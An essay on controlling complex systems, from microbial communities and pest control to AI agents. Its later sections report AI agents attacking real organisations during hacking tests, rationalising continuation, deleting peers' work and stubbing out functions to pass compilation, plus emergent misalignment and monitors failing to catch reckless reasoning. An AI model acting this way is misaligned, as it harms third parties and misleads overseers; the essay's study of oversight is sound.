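In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected to the assumption that nothing changes unless something acts on it. Populations grow and die back at their own rates. Once the model includes this, a single input is enough to control almost any network.

Suppose, for example, that one input raises or lowers two populations, *B* and *C*, by equal amounts. *B* loses half of any excess each day, and *C* keeps all of it. The controller wants to raise *C* by 10 and leave *B* where it started, so she adds 20 to both. A day later, *B* has an excess of 10 and *C* still has an excess of 20. She then removes 10 from both, which returns *B* to its starting level and leaves *C* 10 above its own.

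Suppose the populations are more alike, so that *B* keeps 50% of its excess each day and *C* keeps 51%. The same method still works in theory, but she has to add 1,000 to both and then take away 500 to get a difference of 10. No real population would follow a simple formula while someone did this to it.

Cowan and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They called their result mathematically true but "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and argued that people should ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) studied the energy needed for control, a measure of the total size of the pushes. This energy depends strongly on the number of drivers. It stays manageable in large networks if the controller drives every node directly, which is hard to do in the sea.

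The controller also has to know how the system works. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) lists three requirements: an accurate map of which parts affect which, the laws that describe those effects, and precise values for the parameters in those laws. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. At the time, for example, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible interactions. Liu and Barabási still thought that people could solve many control problems without all the details.

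### Steering a gut

In *A theoretical framework for controlling complex microbial communities*, Angulo, Moog and Liu (2019) looked for the smallest set of "driver species" needed to control a community of bacteria. They assumed that people know which species affect which, but not exactly how. A doctor might raise the numbers of a driver species with a transplant or lower them with a drug. A community of 14 species in the guts of laboratory mice needed five drivers, and one of 20 species in a sea sponge needed ten.

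People who have found the drivers still have to work out what to do with them. In a model with three species, Angulo and colleagues wanted to raise the driver's abundance from 1 to 2 and bring the other two species to new levels. Just adding the missing bacteria failed, but removing most of the driver first and restoring it later worked. A doctor who saw a shortage of a helpful bacterium would be unlikely to start with an antibiotic against it. The removal was necessary in the model because the driver was holding back one of the other species, which had to get past a threshold while the driver was scarce.

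They then simulated communities of 100 species. Control nearly always succeeded when the community started close to the target, but failed more often when the target was further away or the species affected one another more strongly. Stronger interactions also make communities less stable, so instability makes control harder but doesn't rule it out. Sparse communities needed more drivers but were easier to steer, which is another reason not to treat a small number of drivers as a sign that control is easy. When 5% of the links on the map were wrong, the success rate fell by about 30%.

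Complicated dynamics sometimes helped with control. In one simple model, the driver could never change one species without changing another in a fixed way. With more realistic and complicated growth rules, the same driver could steer all three species. Angulo and colleagues conclude that communities with more complicated dynamics need fewer drivers, though working out how to use those drivers may be harder.

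All of this, including the treatment of the mice, was simulated. Laboratory work with real gut bacteria is encouraging but limited. In *Control points for design of taxonomic composition in synthetic human gut communities*, researchers used a model to choose the food and starting amounts of ten species that would make the mixture as diverse as possible. They reached 91% of the theoretical maximum diversity. However, they had assembled the community themselves and measured how each species grew alone, which nobody can do for everything in a person's gut.

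### Breeding whole communities

In principle, people could breed whole ecosystems the way farmers breed cattle. They would grow many copies of an ecosystem, keep the ones that do a job best, and use those to start the next generation, all without learning how they work. If this worked reliably, it would be a strong argument against the claim that people can't direct what they don't understand.

William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias at Binghamton University published the classic attempt to direct ecosystems in 2000. Milius's *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving* describes how they added forest soil to containers of sterilised soil and grew mustard plants in them. They then used soil from the pots with the biggest plants to start the next set of pots, and did the same with the smallest plants in a separate line. In another experiment they selected pond water for its acidity.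 The two lines moved apart, came closer together and moved apart again. Wilson thought such fluctuations were to be expected as complex systems evolve, while an outside biologist wondered how long the differences would last.

Mueller, Juenger and colleagues report in *Artificial Selection on Microbiomes to Breed Microbiomes That Confer Salt-Tolerance to Plants* that the gain in plant growth averaged about 10%, and that unselected soils sometimes did better than selected ones. Results from later attempts have varied widely. In *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023) combined 13 experiments that compared selected communities with communities chosen at random. The selected ones did about 28% better on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% worse to 76% better. Most of the gain comes from one experiment, whose selected communities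 were about nine times as good as the controls at breaking down an antifungal drug. Without that experiment, the average gain falls to 9%, just short of statistical significance.

That experiment compared 92 communities at a time, while most of the others compared 30 or fewer, and it didn't mix the winning communities together before starting the next round. Across all 13 experiments, having more communities and keeping them separate were both associated with better results. Mixing makes the next generation more alike, which leaves the breeder less variation to select from. Thirteen experiments are too few to support firm conclusions, though, and some attempts fail before producing a result. In *Selection of marine bacterial consortia efficient at degrading chitin*, three of nine planned selection experiments never started because the frozen starting communities wouldn't grow.

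### Why the trait doesn't stay

A calf inherits its genes in fixed proportions from its parents, but nothing fixes the proportions of species that one tube of bacteria passes on to the next. Suppose a breeder picks a community with equal amounts of two species because that mix does the job well. If one species doubles ten times during each round of growth and the other nine, there is twice as much of the first after one round. Moving a small sample to a new tube preserves that ratio, so after five rounds it is 32 to 1, and the breeder has lost the equal mix.

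The breeder selects once a round, but natural selection acts constantly inside the tube. It favours whatever grows fastest, including mutants that save energy by no longer doing the job. Lee, Shou and Park (2025) conclude in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* that success in breeding for a particular mixture depends on both the starting mixture and the target mixture.

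In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) dealt with the problem by taking the communities apart. They started with 11 species of bacteria that can live in metalworking fluid, an industrial pollutant, and made 29 communities of four species each. After four days they chose the ten communities that had broken down the most pollutant, allowing for any species that had died out. They separated those ten into their species and built 29 new communities in equal proportions, with a few substitutions. They repeated this for 18 rounds.

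The five best communities broke down about 62% of the pollutant at the start and 73% at the end. In a control line, where the experimenters chose communities at random, the top five reached only 63%. Selection worked, but the result is less impressive because the selected line tried 141 of the only 174 permitted combinations of four species. Such a nearly exhaustive search would not be feasible with a thousand species. The result is also less impressive because a pair of species did at least as well as the best community of four, and all 11 together did worse than some species did alone, so extra complexity did not increase the useful work done here. In *Artificial selection of simulated microbial ecosystems*, selection likewise tended to settle on a single dominant species when one species could easily solve the problem.

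In simulations, as with the lamps and Rule 30, reaching a state was easier than keeping it. In *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 15 species, which allow 32,767 combinations. The method found the best one in 17 of 50 runs. But once the experimenters stopped restoring equal proportions at the start of each round, the mixture shifted and the communities lost much of their ability.

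Mueller and colleagues had more success by letting a plant do some of the regulating. They grew a small grass in increasingly salty soil and passed bacteria from the roots of the plants that grew best to the next round of plants. Plants influence which microbes live on their roots, which Mueller and colleagues compare to the way a thermostat works. After nine rounds, plants with the selected bacteria produced 55% to 205% more seed than the various controls. In earlier rounds, they grew only 12% or 13% more than plants given no bacteria. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and it isn't clear that later rounds added anything.

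### Sewage and biogas

The most successful attempt to put a wild microbial community to work is the activated-sludge process, which engineers in Manchester developed in 1914, long before any of this research. Cities worldwide now use it to treat sewage. Operators blow air through a tank of sewage, and bacteria feed on the waste and grow into clumps. The clumps sink in a second tank, and cleaner water flows off the top. The operators return some of this sludge to the first tank to keep the process going and remove the rest. A typical plant removes about 90% of the organic matter.

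Operators mostly adjust the air, the amount of sludge they return and the amount they remove, rather than choosing the species. This is about as close as any large industry comes to Buchli and Santini's advice to fix a few variables. These settings can strongly affect which species survive. Suppose the bacteria that remove ammonia can grow by 15% a day. They persist if operators remove 10% of the sludge each day but gradually disappear if operators remove 20%, even though neither setting targets them specifically. Operators who want to remove ammonia therefore keep the sludge longer.

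Anaerobic digesters work in a similar way without air. One group of microbes breaks manure or food waste into simpler compounds, others turn these into acids, and a last group turns the products into methane, which people burn as fuel. If an operator adds too much waste at once, the acid producers speed up and the methane producers can't keep up. The tank becomes acidic, which slows the methane producers further, and gas production can collapse. Operators feed the tank less when they see acid rising. Sewage plants can have outbreaks of thread-like bacteria that stop the sludge from sinking.

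So a few people with pumps can direct thousands of interacting species, most of which nobody has ever grown in a laboratory, to do useful work every day. It helps that bacteria eat sewage anyway, and that microbes make methane in any airless marsh. Breaking down industrial fluid is harder. In the model that Vessman and colleagues used, any food a bacterium uses to destroy toxins is food it can't use to grow, so the breeder has to work against natural selection.

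### Toads and wasps

Biological pest control is riskier because people release an animal into the open and usually can't get it back. In 1935 sugar researchers brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them and released the offspring, hoping they would eat the beetles that were damaging the sugar cane. But the grubs do their damage underground, and the adult beetles spend much of their time high on plants, where toads can't reach them. The toads found plenty of other food and have since spread across northern Australia. Their poison has killed large numbers of the native predators that try to eat them.

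The cassava mealybug, a South American insect, reached Africa in the early 1970s and devastated cassava, a root that hundreds of millions of people depend on. Researchers spent years searching South America for the mealybug's natural enemies. In 1981 they found a wasp in Paraguay, *Anagyrus lopezi*, that lays its eggs inside the mealybug. They tested it in quarantine and then released it in Nigeria. It spread through most of Africa's cassava-growing regions and reduced the mealybug to a minor pest in most of them. When researchers caged some plants to keep the wasps off, mealybugs multiplied on them, which showed that the wasp was responsible for the decline.

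The wasp population adjusts to the mealybug population without human direction. Wasps lay their eggs in mealybugs, so their numbers rise when mealybugs become common and fall when mealybugs become scarce. The numbers of a predator with a varied diet, like the toad, don't depend on the pest in this way, so it can flourish while the pest does too.

Success on this scale is unusual. BIOCAT, a database of insects released to control insect pests, lists about 6,200 introductions up to 2010. Roughly a third established a population, and only a tenth brought the pest under satisfactory control. There were about ten introductions per pest. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, people would have controlled about two-thirds of the pests, but they controlled fewer than a third. They controlled some pests repeatedly, partly because they released a proven enemy again in other countries. Other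 pests resisted every introduction, and repeated attempts help much less when they all fail for the same reason.

Direction can also work through a series of small steps. In *Out of Control*, Kelly tells how the naturalist David Wingate set out to save the cahow, a rare seabird, on Nonsuch Island in Bermuda. Wingate built burrows for the birds to use while he replanted the cedar forest. The wind killed the young cedars, so he planted fast-growing foreign trees as a windbreak, and the cedars later replaced them. The new forest suited night herons, which ate the land crabs that had been eating the marsh plants. Wingate lived on the island and could correct each mistake before taking the next step. Pimm warned Kelly that this isn't always possible, because a species that an ecosystem needed while it was forming may no longer exist.

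### What the successes had in common

| | Output easy to measure | Enclosed | Can start again | Few points of intervention | Goal close to what the system already does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment (reliable) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breeding microbial communities (weak on average) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Wasp against mealybug (success) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
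| Toad against beetles (failure) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The bred communities had nearly every advantage that the sewage works had, but still gave poor results on average. The wasp succeeded without the protection of a closed tank. The goal made the difference in both comparisons, because people did well when they wanted something that the organisms would do anyway. These four cases were picked for their contrast, so they can't show that the other conditions are unimportant. An enclosed system and the chance to start again limit the damage when people are wrong, as the toads show.

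The idea that a goal must suit the system is useful only if people can judge the fit in advance, because it is easy to say after any success that the goal suited the system. In 1935, someone could have compared the toad's reach with the beetle's habits. But the record of pest control suggests that even specialists usually misjudge the fit.

An AGI would share some of these conditions during development. It would be enclosed, and its developers could restore an earlier version and try again. They could also intervene at far more points than a sewage engineer can. Some of its output would be easy to measure, such as whether a program passes its tests, but its honesty would not. Much of this would change on release. An AI that acts through other people's accounts is no longer enclosed, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall every copy, just as Queensland can't remove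 all its cane toads.

AI differs most from an ecosystem in the fit between the goal and the system. Natural selection had given bacteria their tendencies long before anyone wanted clean water, so people had to look for a job that suited them, whereas developers can train a network towards the job. A network's weights also don't multiply at their own pace between rounds of training, as bacteria do in a test tube, so the main reason bred communities lose their traits doesn't apply inside a single model. The danger there is the one Sam Marks described, an AI whose only goal is to have its button pressed.

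The test tube is a closer comparison for a large population of AI agents that keep learning, copy themselves or compete for customers. The agents that spread fastest would become more common, even if others did the job better. Vessman and colleagues kept their simulated communities working by restoring the original proportions at every round. Someone would have to do the equivalent for the agents for as long as the population existed, for example by regularly replacing them with tested versions.

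## Whether AI systems have become harder to direct as they grew more capable

Several times since 2020, AI developers have made their systems roughly ten times more capable and then been able to see whether they became harder to manage, which nobody can do with a pond. If greater capability requires giving up some control, the developers' newest systems should be harder to direct than their old ones.

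A system can become easier to direct in one respect and harder in another. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to cut her delivery costs. If it finds no savings, it has failed at the task. If it saves money by cancelling the van's insurance, it has done the task but broken a limit she never thought to state. And if its plan is so intricate that she can't tell whether it is good, she may approve it without really directing the agent. Judging a system's plans gets harder as the system becomes more able than the person supervising it, so good results on ordinary tasks don't show that anyone has solved this problem.

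### Following instructions

Early language models were hard to direct because developers had trained them only to continue a text. When someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model to give the kind of answer that people ranked highly. They called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

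The training made the model slightly worse at some standard tests, including translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training back in, so most of the loss came from their first method and not from a general trade-off between control and capability. Training the model to obey users also did not give OpenAI control over what users did with it. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text that was more toxic than GPT-3's.

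People now give AI much longer jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and people judged whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% at a high-effort setting, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

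Finishing a project takes both skill and attention to the client's brief, so agents can hardly have become much worse at following briefs while their scores rose this fast. The index is less informative about failures, since an agent may fail because it can't do the work or because it does something other than what the client asked. Scores are also based on the delivered work, so an agent that copied another artist's drawings might still pass.

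A long brief is also hard to follow simply because it contains many instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, included required keywords 98% of the time, but got bullet points right only 88% of the time, the number of characters 81% and the number of sentences 73%. A request that specifies bullet points, characters and sentences together should therefore succeed on all three only about 52% of the time, even if the instructions don't interfere with one another. The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. With ten instructions, a model that follows each one 95% of the time gets everything right in 60% of cases, while a model that follows each one 99% of the time does so in 90%.

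Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on up to 500 instructions at once, each to include a particular word in a report. With 500 instructions, the best model included 68% of the words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the strongest models performed steadily up to a point and then declined sharply, while weaker ones began to decline much earlier. So models can meet only a limited number of demands at once, but that number rises with capability, whereas the trade-off implies that it should fall. Including a word is an easy demand, though, and a human writer without a checklist would also forget many of the words.

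### Sixty-four copies and a million checks

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Programmers using Zig have to remember to free memory themselves, whereas Rust does much of this automatically. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5, as he discloses in Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once for 11 days to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, at a cost of about $165,000. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

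He spent three hours working out rules for the translation with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files before going on to the rest. For each piece of code, two other copies of the model had the only job of finding faults in it. When the copies kept making a mistake, he changed their instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. He merged the new version only after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

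Some of Sumner's instructions didn't work as intended, according to Bun's account. The copies shared a workspace, and within about two minutes some of them were shelving or deleting one another's unfinished work. Later, when he asked them to make all the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He ended each of these problems by adding a rule. For tests that used up the machine's memory, he had the operating system enforce limits instead of relying on rules, but the machine still crashed several times.

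One person directed 64 agents through a translation this large, which is strong evidence against the idea that capable systems resist direction in general. He had an unusually exact statement of what he wanted, which helped, and he could test the output and start again when it was wrong. The tests still had gaps, and the team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one case the agents had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

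Releasing the new version took much longer than writing it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no official release by 27 July, more than ten weeks after Sumner had merged the code. Over 18 days that month, the number of open changes proposed by the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and counts more than 5,000 open proposals from all sources. However, the program evidently worked, since Willison (2026) discovered in July that the Rust version was already running on users' computers inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The backlog suggests agents were proposing changes faster than anyone could decide on them.

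People also do a lot of the directing at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. This shows how far the AI was from working alone, but not how well people could direct it. The figure would be evidence of weak control only if people had to step in because the AI had departed from clear instructions, and it doesn't separate those cases from the ones where somebody had to decide what to build.

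### Limits that nobody stated

The agents that inserted empty functions had followed their instructions literally. In tests of hacking skill, agents that interpreted their instructions in a similarly narrow way damaged real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and in July 2026 it reported three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth.

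| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public store of Python software, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |
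| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

None of the prompts listed which systems were out of bounds. A human tester would know not to attack a stranger's database, so these are failures to keep to an unstated limit.

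Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes about what was real, but later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence one piece at a time were far more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing the task and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

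The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, though it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, with effects on real people and organisations. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The two rates come from very different conditions, so an average over all uses would be little help in predicting what happens in the next unusual one. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem because they never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

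Greater capability may not explain these cases. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models of its time, but the research model was about equally capable and stopped when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because in most reruns it carried on. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This improvement is uncertain, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined since the Claude 4 models and that extra alignment training reduced it.

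Greater capability gave Mythos 5 more opportunity to act recklessly. It needed an email address to publish its package, and first tried to pay for a phone number to get one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the software store had forgotten to block. An equally reckless but weaker model would have got stuck at the phone number, and nobody would have noticed its recklessness. Older models therefore have a good record partly because they were less capable.

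### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Failures of direction come in two kinds that call for different remedies. A system may reliably do the wrong thing, or it may do something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between them by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

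error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even among attempts at the same question, where the longer half were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.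 In a separate survey, one group of people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This fits the idea that capable things are hard to control, but the survey measured only people's opinions.

A rise in incoherence doesn't mean a system has become harder to direct. For example, one could score each run of Anthropic's simulated incident as 1 if the model acted harmfully and 0 if it didn't, with 0 as the right answer.

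| | Harmful runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

The newer models are far more incoherent by this measure, but also far safer. Hägele and colleagues state that a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of those errors is inconsistent, and the larger models in their tests did make fewer errors.

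Inconsistent errors are easier to correct when people can repeat the task. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces the variance in inverse proportion to their number, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Many real-world actions, such as sending an email, can't be averaged once an agent has taken them, so a single bad attempt has its full effect.

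Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. The Anthropic incidents don't fit either description very well. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours and never departed from the exercise people had given them, but they went wrong in the means they used to carry it out. The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly used tasks with a known right answer, because bias can't be defined without one, and training had rewarded roughly the right thing on the tasks they used. Hägele and colleagues warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

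### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model did neither. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a security class. The model seems to have picked up a general character from the examples as well as a habit of writing insecure code.

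Emergent misalignment is the sort of side effect that Steinhardt would expect from a complex system, where changing one part affects others. It also occurs in less capable systems. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, among other things, and found it even in a model with only half a billion weights. The spread of a change through a model can also help developers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) reversed the effect with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. Emergent misalignment shows that developers can easily change more than they meant to, which makes testing after each change important, but it doesn't show that the changes are irreversible.

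### Groups of agents

A group of agents resembles an ecosystem more closely than a single model does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares several ways of organising such a group. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program combines their results. In a centralised group, one agent divides up the task and monitors the others. In a decentralised group, the agents debate until they reach a consensus.

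The best arrangement depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a centralised group did about 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised groups had a small advantage. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Using a group also helped little, or made results worse, once a single agent could already do about 45% of a task. As models improve, developers may therefore have less reason to build the systems that most resemble an ecosystem.

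*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares a simple theory with figures showing that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 in centralised groups. If ten agents each handle one part of a job, each with a 1% chance of making a mistake, and nobody checks their work, the job goes wrong 9.6% of the time. If a coordinator catches three in four mistakes, it goes wrong about 2.5% of the time. The failure rate without checking is 3.9 times the rate with a coordinator, which matches the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4.

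The theory fits the ratio better than it fits the factors. It implies that ten agents can at most multiply the failure rate of one agent by ten, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. An agent that already fails more than 6% of the time can't fail 17 times as often, however many agents there are. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also defines a measure of the extra work that errors cause along the way, and the factors make more sense as values of that measure. The theory also assumes that the agents err independently, but copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

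Even so, the comparison favours putting something in charge of the agents. In Sumner's port, a ban on certain commands stopped his copies from wiping out one another's work, which suggests that a shared rule is sometimes enough. Both cases are easier to direct than a pond, because the agents shared a task and none of them reproduced by doing something else.

### Supervising something more able

In all these cases people could eventually tell what had gone wrong. To study what happens when supervisors can't tell, researchers have used weak models as stand-ins for people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a teacher model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, with many mistakes, and trained a much stronger student, GPT-4, on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's score with perfect labels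 the student could still recover. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% with perfect labels, a student that scores 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 regularly did better than its teacher. When trained with a method that encouraged it to disagree with its teacher when confident, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It improved on its teacher much less when judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task nearer to what supervisors of an AGI would have to teach. GPT-4 also had no reason to exploit its teacher's mistakes. A system with such a reason could do so, as Steinhardt feared.

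In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones that work against them. They had the weaker models try to catch or outwit the stronger ones in games, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point gap in chess means the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. At that gap, the supervisor succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 10% of attempts to find a hidden flaw in code. Its chances fell further against stronger opponents.

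This is the clearest sign of a trade-off in the studies of AI, but it concerns the gap between the system and its supervisor. If the supervisor improves as fast as the system, the gap stays the same, and Belrose and Pope expect AI assistants to make that possible. The Mythos 5 incident shows one way this could fail. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the attack because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

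Outside reviewers have also doubted how much of the present safety comes from control. One example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

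If METR is right, growing capability will use up the margin that keeps the risk low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either a real trade-off between capability and control or a shortage of good safety work would produce this situation, and a risk rating doesn't distinguish between them.

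### What would show a trade-off

Counting incidents won't settle whether AI systems have become harder to direct, because people give more capable systems harder jobs. Suppose an old model does only one-hour jobs and oversteps its limits in 1% of them. A new model oversteps in 0.5% of one-hour jobs, but people also give it an equal number of ten-hour jobs, which the old model couldn't do, and it oversteps in 4% of those. Its overall rate is 2.25%, more than twice the old model's, even though it oversteps less often in the jobs both can do. The public has good reason to worry about the higher rate, but that rate isn't evidence that capability made the model harder to direct.

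A fair test would give models of different ability the same jobs and the same chances to overstep, and would record the effort that went into directing them. Developers could train a series of increasingly capable models, give each one the same amount of training in respecting limits, and then repeat the series with larger amounts. If reliability fell as capability rose but more of this training restored it, more capable models would take more effort to direct. If the training restored reliability only by making the models worse at permitted work, developers would face the trade-off that Wolfram describes. If no amount of training helped beyond some level of capability, that level would be the hard limit that Minai and Yampolskiy expect.

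METR (2026) provides part of the necessary scale by rating incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and how deceptive it was. Calculating a rate would also require recording the runs in which an agent could have overstepped but didn't. Testing supervisors requires a different experiment, in which researchers hide known faults in the work of increasingly capable models and count how many the same group of people can find.

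Even a clear result from such tests would be about capability, while the original argument is about complexity. Capability and complexity have grown together in AI, and hardly any of these studies separate them. A study could do so by taking a single agent and a decentralised group that perform equally well on a task, changing the goal halfway through, and comparing how quickly each switches to the new goal.
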